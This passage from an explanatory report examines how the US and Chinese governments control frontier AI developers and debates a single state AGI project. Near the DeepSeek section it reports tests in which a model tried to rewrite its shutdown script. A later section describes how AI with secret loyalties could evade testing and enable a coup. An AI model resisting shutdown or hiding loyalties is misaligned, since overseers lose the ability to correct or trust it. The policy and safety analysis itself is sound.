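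The events of 2026 partly fit the forecast. Every frontier developer remained privately owned, and officials intervened mainly where they saw a security risk. But officials used quite different methods each time, with different results.

| Episode | Means the government used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Military use of Claude | Loss of contracts and exclusion from the supply chain | Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer |
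| June order | Voluntary early access | Officials can test models before release |
| Fable 5 | A directive with an unclear legal basis | Anthropic restricted access, then restored it |
| Cryptography | A reported request from the NSA | The companies kept their methods secret and announced no pause |

In these cases, the government never gained the right to order training, hold the weights or appoint anyone at a developer. It was most successful at limiting access to a model, and it failed to change Anthropic's terms for selling one. Anthropic lost a customer by refusing a contract, whereas defying a restriction on Fable 5 might have put it in conflict with several agencies and its own cloud supplier at once.

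The forecast was wrong about one kind of control. It included the possibility that the government would forbid developers from supplying AI for autonomous weapons or certain kinds of surveillance, but the Pentagon instead tried to remove Anthropic's own restrictions on both. State control can make the use of a model more or less cautious, depending on what officials want.

Government control has not grown steadily. A court struck down the broadest measures against Anthropic, and the June order did not introduce licensing. The Cairo Review still expects control to increase gradually, from monitoring developers to requiring permission for some releases, and then to secret government work inside private companies. A dangerous new AI capability, a military that depends on these models or a Chinese breakthrough could each speed up the increase.

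### Bills to let a regulator block a model

Congress could replace improvised pressure with a power set out in law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate frontier models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

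Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so developers might not know in advance what would get a model blocked. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

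Anthropic has circulated a weaker bill of its own, which Politico published in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part.

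In practice, the two bills differ most while the evidence is still disputed. Schiff's bill keeps an advanced model unreleased until the regulator approves it, so delay costs the developer money. Under Anthropic's, the developer can release the model unless the government wins in court, so the public bears the risk in the meantime. Catastrophic risks are hard to prove in advance, and a court would probably need weeks to hear experts on both sides. Fable 5 illustrates the opposite danger, that a regulator with a low burden of proof could withdraw a useful model on weak evidence.

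A legal power to block models would settle who decides and give developers a decision they could appeal. It would not by itself make the regulator independent, because the Commerce Department answers to the President, whose administration was punishing Anthropic while deciding what to do about its models. A President could delay one company's release over a political quarrel and approve a rival's. Requiring the department to publish its reasons and courts to review its decisions quickly would make that harder. None of the three bills is law, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them when a new Congress meets in January 2027.

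### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Voters can replace a President but not Amodei, and Congress can change the law or refuse to fund a military programme. If each supplier could set its own rules for war, the armed forces' options would depend on which company's product they had bought. Anthropic's two limits appeal to many people, but another developer might refuse to let the government use its model to enforce an environmental law or defend a particular ally.

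A fixed limit can also go wrong in an emergency. Suppose hundreds of drones attack a base too quickly for soldiers to choose each target, and the base's defences run on Claude. A ban on autonomous weapons might forbid the only effective response. If Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, the commander would have to call Anthropic for permission.

One argument for letting a developer refuse is that government lawyers decide first what counts as "lawful", often in secret, and courts may not hear of a programme for years. Many surveillance laws also date from a time when watching people took a lot of work. An official may be free to read one person's public posts, but a model could read everyone's and compile a file on each citizen. Mass surveillance used to need thousands of staff, any of whom could object, resign or tell a journalist. If AI does their work, the developer may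 be one of the few parties left who can refuse.

Developers also know where their models fail. Amodei's objection to lethal autonomous warfare was partly a warning about reliability, and the Pentagon would presumably want the same warning from an aircraft engine maker. Anthropic declined to sell on certain terms and offered to help with the move to another supplier. It did not try to stop an operation or switch off a model, and elected officials remained free to do whatever the law allowed with another company's product.

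The effect of a company's refusal depends on how many other suppliers there are. If only one company had a model good enough for a military task, its refusal would be a veto over policy, and the argument for overriding it would be much stronger. When several companies have such models, the government can use another supplier, so a refusal protects citizens only if the others refuse too. Henderson warned in her dissent that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Few companies would take that risk when a rival is ready to accept the contract.

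## China: state direction of private developers

China's leading AI developers are mostly private companies. They include DeepSeek, the technology groups Alibaba and ByteDance, and the start-ups Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Chinese officials have more ways to influence them than the US government has to influence Anthropic, and the companies can't expect a court to protect them, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering". In Grossman and Hart's terms, an owner decides whatever contracts and the law leave open. Chinese law leaves owners less to decide, and officials can narrow their choices further at short notice.

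### Approval before a public launch

Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to assess the chatbot's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from calls to overthrow the socialist system to copyright infringement, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse, but no more than 5 percent of a separate set of harmless questions.

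Registration gives the CAC power over how a model behaves and whether the public can use it. Companies still decide whether to train a model, since the rules don't cover models that never serve the Chinese public. The rules also don't forbid publishing weights, though anyone who uses published weights to run a public service in China must register that service.

### Compute, contracts and money

American export controls have left Chinese developers short of advanced chips, so anyone who can supply computing power has some influence over training. The government is pressing state-owned enterprises to invest more in data centres. The current five-year plan also covers leasing, public purchases of computing services, and national monitoring and dispatch of capacity, according to The Cairo Review. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some local governments were cutting electricity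 bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. A developer can turn down a subsidy, but that is harder if its next model depends on it. An analysis in Lawfare argues that tighter American controls would backfire by making Chinese firms more dependent on the state and more willing to follow its priorities.

Procurement mainly affects a model's behaviour, since a large customer can ask for changes or go elsewhere. Many local governments and state companies adopted DeepSeek's models in early 2025. They could run the models on their own machines without a contract because DeepSeek had published the weights. DeepSeek therefore could not have withdrawn the models or set conditions on military use like those Anthropic set for the Pentagon.

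The state is also China's biggest technology venture capitalist (Chen, 2026, *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*). In March 2025, for example, investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan into Zhipu. A founder who will soon need more money has good reason to keep such a city happy, even though a minority stake like this doesn't let the city choose the chief executive.

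### Party branches and 1 percent stakes

Chinese companies must let Communist Party members organise at work, and the party's constitution requires a branch wherever there are at least three full members. In a state-owned enterprise, the party committee discusses and decides major matters, but in a private firm its formal role is narrower and includes guiding the firm to obey the law and checking that it does. A party committee at an AI start-up therefore holds none of the six control rights on paper, but it can still pass officials' wishes to managers and news of the company to officials. How much this matters probably depends on whether senior managers belong to the committee, which outsiders can rarely find out.

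Special management shares come closer to the right to appoint. These are small stakes, often 1 percent, that give a state investor a board seat. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund under the CAC, bought 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary and took one of its three board seats. The subsidiary held licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. In January 2023 the Financial Times reported that the CAC's fund had taken a similar stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary.

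The other two directors can outvote the state's director, so the seat carries less formal power than the American government's veto at US Steel. But they know that their colleague represents the regulator that licenses their products. Both stakes were in businesses that distribute news and video, not in parent companies. The stakes are good evidence that the state controls content, but poor evidence that it directs the training of ByteDance's Doubao models or Alibaba's Qwen.

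### Foreign buyers and staff travel

The best-documented case of the state reversing a company's decision involves Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Its Chinese founders had moved the company abroad, and Meta bought it for $2 billion. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind the purchase, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Officials owned no part of Manus, but they overruled its founders, its investors and Meta on who should control it.

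New rules on overseas deals followed in June. Since 16 October, the commerce ministry has also required companies to register before exporting any technology on a draft control list. Under the ministry's announcement, 商务部 (2026), a technology is exported if its owner or actual controller becomes foreign, even if no file leaves China. These rules limit who can acquire the power to appoint a developer's managers, but leave its present owners in place.

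Since early 2026, some leading AI specialists at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private companies have needed approval to travel abroad. By September, officials had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips, according to Bloomberg reporting (summarised in 黃, *怕都跑去美國？*, 2026). Separate rules, in force since 15 September, let the state stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export regulations. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that such offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

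Travel limits do not directly affect any of the six control rights, but they weaken employees' bargaining position. OpenAI's staff forced their board to back down in 2023 because they could all leave for Microsoft. Engineers at DeepSeek can still threaten to join Alibaba, but threatening to join Meta is much harder.

### DeepSeek's owner and the state

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer (Griessel, 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*). The company took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion (Li, 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*). Liang led the round, which secured his control of the company (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). A second round in October raised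 nearly $16 billion from investors including the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL and some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions (The Information, *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*).

State pressure on DeepSeek began long before the state institutions invested. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the company, after the success of its R1 model that January, to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training, kept trying to use Huawei's to answer users, and released the model late. If the report is right, officials temporarily changed one of a developer's most important decisions before the state owned any shares in the company.

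The CAC has also been investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot passed their users' prompts to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026). So Liang apparently still decides what to train and whom to employ, while officials influence which chips he uses, which services he can offer in China and which of his staff can go abroad.

### Why the state has not taken over

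Officials have not published their reasons for leaving the companies in private hands, so analysts infer them from policy documents and the state's actions. The Cairo Review argues that a takeover would make the companies less useful, because they depend on young engineers who expect to become rich, contact with researchers abroad, and rivalry between firms in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou. A state laboratory might have all the chips it needed and still fall behind because its best people had left and the rest spent their time reporting to officials. This explanation fits Chinese policy documents, which emphasise attracting talent, reforming pay and supporting private firms.

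A takeover would also gain the Chinese state less than it would gain the US government, because Chinese officials can already get much of what they want through licences, compute and informal instructions. According to the Cairo Review, they would consider harsher measures if a company became indispensable and resisted guidance, if a model caused a serious incident, or if war over Taiwan seemed close. Other possible triggers are an American breakthrough and the use of foreign data centres beyond the state's reach. Even then, the Cairo Review predicts that the government would tighten licensing and require companies to give it access before any seizure.

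The travel limits are less consistent with the wish to protect talent. Bloomberg's report suggests they may push ambitious specialists to leave early in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to stop.

### "Nationalised in all but name"

Many American analysts think there is no real difference between steering a company and owning it, because a state that can cancel a sale, keep engineers in the country, withhold compute and block a launch has little use for shares. It may not even have to give orders, because managers who know what happened to others will avoid a confrontation. In November 2020, officials halted Ant Group's record share sale soon after Jack Ma, who controlled the payments company and had co-founded Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. By January 2023, Ma had agreed to cut his voting power in Ant from more than half to about 6 percent.

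The Ant case shows that the state can end a founder's control of a company it doesn't own. Ant's other shareholders and managers stayed, and the state did not start running the business. China's AI companies also behave more like competitors than departments of one ministry. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai each publish some models and keep others closed. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in military work, whereas American laboratories supply the Pentagon and intelligence agencies.

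A known refusal would be the best test of whether the state controls a private developer. A developer that turned down a request officials cared about and kept its licences, compute and chief executive would be hard to call nationalised. Private ownership would mean little if officials replaced the chief executive, chose which models the company trained or took custody of unpublished weights. The lack of public refusals does not settle the question, since companies may be obeying every request or officials may be asking for little.

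The recent argument over exports is slightly more informative. In July the commerce ministry discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to limit foreigners' downloads of Chinese model weights, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Companies reportedly warned regulators about the effects of tighter controls (TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*). The October draft was much milder, and the ministry said it had taken the main companies' views into account (央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026)). This looks like bargaining, which would be odd between an owner and its own departments. But President Xi Jinping had publicly endorsed open source on 17 July, so officials may just have followed him.

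### Why a controlling state lets companies publish weights

Neither the state nor the developer can recall model weights once they are published. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) is sure that the government could stop open-weight releases, and concludes that officials have so far found the risks acceptable.

China benefits considerably from free models, which put Chinese technology into products around the world, win goodwill, bring customers to Chinese cloud companies and undercut expensive American rivals. Free models also suit start-ups that lack the chips to both serve millions of users and train the next model, because many users run the models on their own hardware.

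The state also gives up less control at home than it might seem. Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents using open models, since the strongest models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience must get past identity checks and surveillance. Developers also train some political limits into the weights. The state's loss of control is mostly over how the models are used abroad. Webster thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests could change officials' minds about open models. In July the American and British governments still rated the offensive cyber abilities of recent Chinese models as significantly behind.

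The October draft adds 23 AI technologies to China's export control list. It would ban exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of other AI technologies, including models with more than 2 trillion parameters (财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026)). Parameters are the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 谢 and 黄 (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua that the treatment of a restricted model depends on how it reaches foreign users.

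| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or requests to the developer's servers | No licence needed |
| As a light version on the user's own device | No licence needed |
| On the developer's own cloud abroad | Near-automatic licence |
| Through publication of the weights | Near-automatic licence |
| Installed on a foreign customer's machines | Ordinary export licence |

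The controls don't cover technology that is already public, so a company would find it easier to publish a model for the whole world than to install it for one customer in Singapore. That makes sense as industrial policy but not as security policy, because a hostile government could download the published version.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and the registration rule applies until the final list takes effect. In October, DeepSeek and MiniMax became the first developers known to have completed registration. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) describes this as state approval, although the ministry's announcement requires only registration. MiniMax's registration includes models it has not yet released, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026), so officials can learn about an irreversible step before the company takes it. By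 the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues, this becomes control only if officials can also refuse in time, and a near-automatic licence could easily become a discretionary one.

Some Chinese legal experts already want to go further. At a round table in May, they proposed requiring a simple filing for basic open-source tools and security reviews for more advanced ones, and banning developers from publishing the most sensitive frontier models or sending them abroad. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary.

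DeepSeek has meanwhile introduced its own check on releasing model weights. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that, under a policy published on 3 December, the company now decides separately whether to offer a model online and whether to release its weights. It will compare each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed ones. About a week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI had published tests in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down 12 percent of the time with the provider's filters on and 40 percent of the time without them. People who download the weights can run the model without those filters.

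## A single AGI project run by the US government

China steers its AI developers but leaves them privately owned. Some Americans want their government to go further by replacing competing companies with a single government-run project. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in secret during the Second World War. No such AGI project exists, and most official plans that use the name would put far less under state control than the original did.

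### From a 2024 forecast to a 2026 task force

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised this idea in June 2024 in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He forecast that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because it would not leave superintelligence to a start-up. He expected the leading laboratories to combine their work more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. Companies might still take part as contractors, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do for the Pentagon. Officials would decide which models to train, who could use them and when to stop, regardless of who owned the shares.

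That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites the call as a sign that the government may seek more control. The commission's recommendation was milder than the name suggests, as it proposed long-term contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The government would have become a very large customer, but the companies would have kept the model weights.

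President Trump's November 2025 order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), also invokes the Manhattan Project. It directs the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and federal scientific data on one platform and train models for fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), the mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade. Companies join through research agreements, and the order does not take any of their assets.

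The Genesis Mission is also small by the standards of frontier AI. It had 297 projects in its first year, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026). *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that the department announced $159 million of new project awards in October. Anthropic's fixed computing commitments are more than 1,600 times as large as those awards. The mission's director, Darío Gil, has been asking Congress for more money for months, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). The state controls the scientific models it trains itself, but the mission gives it no control over Claude or ChatGPT.

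Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has circulated a draft bill that mentions "potential nationalization", a phrase from an earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Under Blackburn's draft, the Energy Department would evaluate advanced models and prepare options for Congress, including a state takeover, in case superintelligence looked likely. The draft would not commit the government to a takeover.

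In August 2026, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made the most explicit case for nationalisation in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They propose splitting each company in two. The researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, under congressional oversight and on civil-service pay. The computing would become a regulated utility, often under local or regional ownership. All six control rights would pass to public bodies, though not all to the same one.

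However, Schneier and Sanders's plan applies only if the companies fail financially, and investors readily bought Anthropic's shares three months later. They also consider AGI a fanciful goal and would have the laboratories work on useful public services, so the state AI project they propose would hardly be an AGI project.

In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and its members include Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026), so the report is due in early February 2027. The task force coordinates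 policy and controls no compute or weights.

A government might be able to gain a monopoly without buying out other developers. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the President could use the Defense Production Act to direct scarce chips and data centres to a state project. Other developers would keep their shareholders and managers but lack the compute for frontier training. She adds that lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this, especially without the involvement of Congress or the courts.

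### Who knew about the Manhattan Project

At its peak the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people, and it cost around $2 billion. Almost nobody in Congress knew what the money was for, because the War Department hid it under vague budget headings. By February 1944 the sums were too large to hide, so Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives. Four senators learned of the project in June. These seven helped get the funding approved without telling their colleagues what it was for. A few more members visited the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in May 1945.

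Harry Truman nearly uncovered the project as a senator. He led a committee that looked for waste in war spending, and in June 1943 he asked about a vast site in Washington state, where the Army was building reactors to make plutonium. Stimson asked him to leave it alone, and Truman did. He had learned something about the site's purpose, because he wrote to a friend that July about a plant for a secret weapon. But Roosevelt told him nothing about the project during his 82 days as vice president. Stimson first mentioned it to him on 12 April 1945, the evening he became President, and gave him a full briefing on 25 April with General Leslie Groves, who ran it. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima less than 15 weeks later.

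Congress could have stopped the Manhattan Project at any time by refusing to fund it. But it had no real control by the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues, because almost none of its members could detect a problem or challenge a decision. Even the President's control was loose at first. The military's orders in July 1945 allowed it to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. Truman did not require his express permission for another until 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki.

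The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the programme from the Army to a new Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission owned the country's nuclear material and the plants that made it, but needed the President's approval at least once a year to produce bombs. The armed forces could have the bombs only if the President ordered it. The act also set up a committee of nine senators and nine representatives, which the commission had to keep "fully and currently informed".

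The act therefore divided the powers to make appointments, order production and hold the weapons, and it gave a congressional committee the right to be informed in advance. It did little for the public, because it made most information about nuclear weapons secret by default. The committee also came to promote nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

If Congress copied the 1946 act for AI, the President could probably dismiss the new commissioners over a disagreement. The act gave its commissioners the same protection from dismissal that the Supreme Court refused to uphold for the Federal Trade Commission in *Slaughter*, and an AI commission that ran laboratories and controlled frontier models would probably exercise executive power. The Genesis order has no equivalent of the 1946 committee. It requires the energy secretary to report to the President every year but doesn't mention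 reports to Congress, which still decides the budget.

### Would one project end the race?

An accountable project could still be a mistake if several competing projects would be safer. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Davidson and Hadshar, examines this question and defines centralisation as merging all the projects or closing all but the leader. Davidson and Hadshar treat "Western" as roughly meaning American because they see no plausible AGI developer outside the United States and China.

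Companies that fear falling behind may skimp on safety or refuse to pause when a model becomes dangerous. A single project would face no such pressure from Western rivals. Davidson and Hadshar expect a smaller safety gain than this suggests, because teams inside one organisation can race each other too, and a regulator could restrain several companies. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since companies look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to appear responsible, and try to sell safer products if customers can tell the difference.

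In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. On 12 September, within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories all endorsed slower development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

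*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) explains that the chief executives' plans depend on competitors doing the same and, to some extent, on government regulation. Amodei wants frontier developers to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from the US and other democratic governments. Altman accepts that safety work will slow progress, but says AI will still advance rapidly. OpenAI put off going public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

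These statements are reasonable evidence that executives feel unable to slow down much by themselves. But the companies could benefit from blaming their rivals, especially if they also get relief from antitrust law, and any of them could slow its own work at any time. Anthropic did act on its own when it promised outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman said OpenAI would follow, which is a small example of competition encouraging outside oversight.

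The statements also don't clearly favour a single project. If competitors can agree on a pace and let someone check it, the government doesn't have to merge them. By early October AI executives had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, under which the industry would mostly police itself. Nobody yet knows whether they will keep to it when doing so would mean losing an advantage. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objects that a few powerful companies in one country would be setting the rules for everyone, and a state monopoly would be open to the same objection.

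Neither a merger nor an accord among American companies removes competition with China. Pooling American compute might lengthen the US lead and so give the project more time to be careful later. Davidson and Hadshar list several reasons why it might not:

- China might pool its own resources in response, or try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan.
- A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer new ideas.
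- A government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause, even with a long lead.

Amodei would negotiate with China, starting with a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder to agree on, a limit on how fast AI improves itself harder still, and a general slowdown hardest of all. A single project might simplify the American side of such talks, but China would still have to agree.

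### Guarding the weights

A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, so if several developers have equally good models, a thief has several chances to steal one. A single government project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and the full help of the intelligence agencies. Hastings-Woodhouse cites research from the think tank RAND, which found that developers may be unable to keep out the most capable states without government help.

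That is an argument for government help, but the government could also give that help to several companies or require them to pay for it. A single project would also be a more valuable target, and might provoke serious attacks sooner, before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies would have.

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the weights of a single project would be harder to steal, but that attempts to steal them would intensify. They think a single project would do more to keep dangerous models away from criminals and weaker states than from China. China has the resources for a long campaign, and its motive would grow most if the United States centralised.

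### The case against one centre of power

Davidson and Hadshar lean against a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. It would have more compute and talent than any of several competitors, and few outsiders would know enough about frontier AI to expose abuses. It would also have less reason to share its models. OpenAI has to sell good models at competitive prices because customers can go to Anthropic or Google. A monopoly could keep its best model for itself, leaving everyone else much weaker by comparison. A President can also work closely with one project more easily than with five, so the government and the project would become less independent of each other.

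Rules could require the project to publish its risk assessments, sell access, and stay out of lobbying and the media. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such rules would last, because the project could drop them once it was powerful. If it stopped selling access, it would be breaking a policy but, as a monopoly, would not lose income to a competitor.

They stress how uncertain they are, and say readers shouldn't be very confident that centralising would be good. Their own guess could be wrong if only a single project could be made secure, if regulation failed to restrain competing companies, or if China didn't speed up in response. It also depends on how one ranks the dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues its own goals below 10 percent. A reader who puts it at 50 percent might accept a greater risk of dictatorship for a better chance of stopping in time. They also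 think that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than the number of projects.

One reader objected that more AGI projects would mean a greater risk of disaster, because each project might produce an AI that people can't control, and one such AI could be enough. If each project has an independent 5 percent chance of producing one, the chance of at least one such AI is 5 percent with a single project and 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, with five.

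Davidson replied that a success could spread as well. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to control advanced AI, it can share the method, or at least prove to regulators and competitors that one exists. If each project has a 40 percent chance of finding such a method, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 percent. Both calculations assume that the projects are independent, which is doubtful when they use similar methods. The underlying disagreement is about whether one safe AI could protect people from a dangerous one. Davidson thinks that successes matter more for now, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons able to end civilisation. His critic thinks attack will usually be easier than defence, and doubts that companies would share valuable methods with competitors.

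Some people favour planning a state project now because they think one is inevitable. Rising training costs favour fewer developers, but not necessarily one. If training AGI costs each developer $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two companies can split the revenue and both make a profit. A government can also protect its security interests through contracts with private developers. *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, questions the common assumption that one firm will build AGI under central control, even if progress is fast.

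### How AI could let a few people seize power

Anyone who wants to take over a state by force has always needed many other people. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to run the ministries, and enough of the public has to go along. In August 1991, opponents of Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, tried to seize control of the Soviet Union. But a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

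Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing the people who might refuse. Autonomous weapons could do the work of soldiers, and AI systems could write the orders, run the agencies, watch opponents and plan the operation. If enough of these machines obeyed them, the leaders would need the help of only a small group of people.

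A head of state could openly order that military and government AI put the head of state's commands above the law, perhaps citing efficiency or an emergency. Developers could also give a model a secret loyalty, training it to behave normally while covertly serving a person or group. Such a model could pass its tests, help design its successors and give them the same loyalty. A small group could also gain power by keeping the strongest models to itself, leaving its opponents with nothing comparable for planning, persuasion or cyberattacks.

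A single state project would make each of these easier. Few independent experts could check its models for hidden loyalties, no competitor would push the project to release its best model, and its leaders would already be close to the people who command the armed forces. A government that trained its own model also wouldn't need a company's agreement to use it, whereas today Anthropic can refuse to supply Claude to the Pentagon for mass surveillance of Americans.

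Having several companies does not fully protect against secret loyalties, because a chief executive could install one too. Davidson and Hadshar note that a fierce race gives executives an excuse to skip internal checks. The threat also depends on abilities that AI and robots may not have for some time. As long as an army needs many people to fight and maintain its equipment, those people can still refuse orders.

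### Safeguards for a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. She asks how to make a centralised project safer, and her strongest proposal is a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or refuse new training runs. Developers would have to show that it was safe to continue before each new stage. Both leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause.

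Other features would get information to people who could act on it. Technical teams would report at regular intervals (such as every quarter), whenever they increased training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list. Urgent warnings would go through a channel modelled on CRITIC, a government system for alerting the President and other top officials to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time for such messages from nine and a half hours to less than one. Auditors and a separate risk team would check the managers' work. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes having specialists track foreign projects and plan for crises, developing ways to verify an international agreement, and limiting how far AI could speed up the project's own research.

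She also wants a formal dissent process in which a representative argues an anonymous employee's case and someone must rule on it. The Manhattan Project shows why that could matter. In July 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues petitioned Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had heard and refused the surrender terms. The petition went through Groves's organisation, and Truman apparently never saw it.

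Davidson and Hadshar suggest limiting the project to safety tests and pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of building a model. It would then have to give several private companies access to models nearly as good as its best. Those companies would adapt the models and compete to sell them, so the project could not charge the public monopoly prices or choose every product.

They also suggest making any leading developer sell the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best model, so that it doesn't get too far ahead. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips. If the leader's best model took the equivalent of 10²⁷ operations, competitors could buy the weights of one that took 10²⁶.

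| Safeguard | Control right it divides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Board approval of each new training run | Ordering training | The President might replace the board |
| Emergency pause that staff can trigger | Stopping the system | Managers could restart it |
| Reports, audits and a dissent channel | None directly | Informed people may lack power to act |
| Pre-training only, with access for several companies | Setting behaviour and granting access | The project still holds the best weights |
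| Sale of weaker models' weights | Holding the weights, for older models | More copies for thieves to steal |
| Senate approval of the project's leaders | Appointing | The President can probably still dismiss them |

The power to appoint and dismiss board members is the hardest to divide. Congress could require the Senate to confirm the President's nominees, but after *Slaughter* it probably couldn't protect them from dismissal, and a board the President can dismiss may not refuse a training run the President wants. As with Sanders's commission, a quorum rule would help, because the project would have to stop if too many seats were vacant. Congress could also fund the project one year at a time. Both measures would work only if enough members of Congress knew what the project was doing, so an equivalent of the 1946 committee would be more useful than another internal audit.

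Giving outside companies their own copies of the weights would be harder to reverse than any rule about the board. A President who wanted the copies back would have to take them from several companies, which could go to court. But each company would have to guard its copy, and the project would lose much of the security advantage that was supposed to justify it. If the companies instead adapted the models on the project's machines, the weights would be safer, but the project could cut the companies off at any time.

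## An international AGI project on the model of CERN or Intelsat

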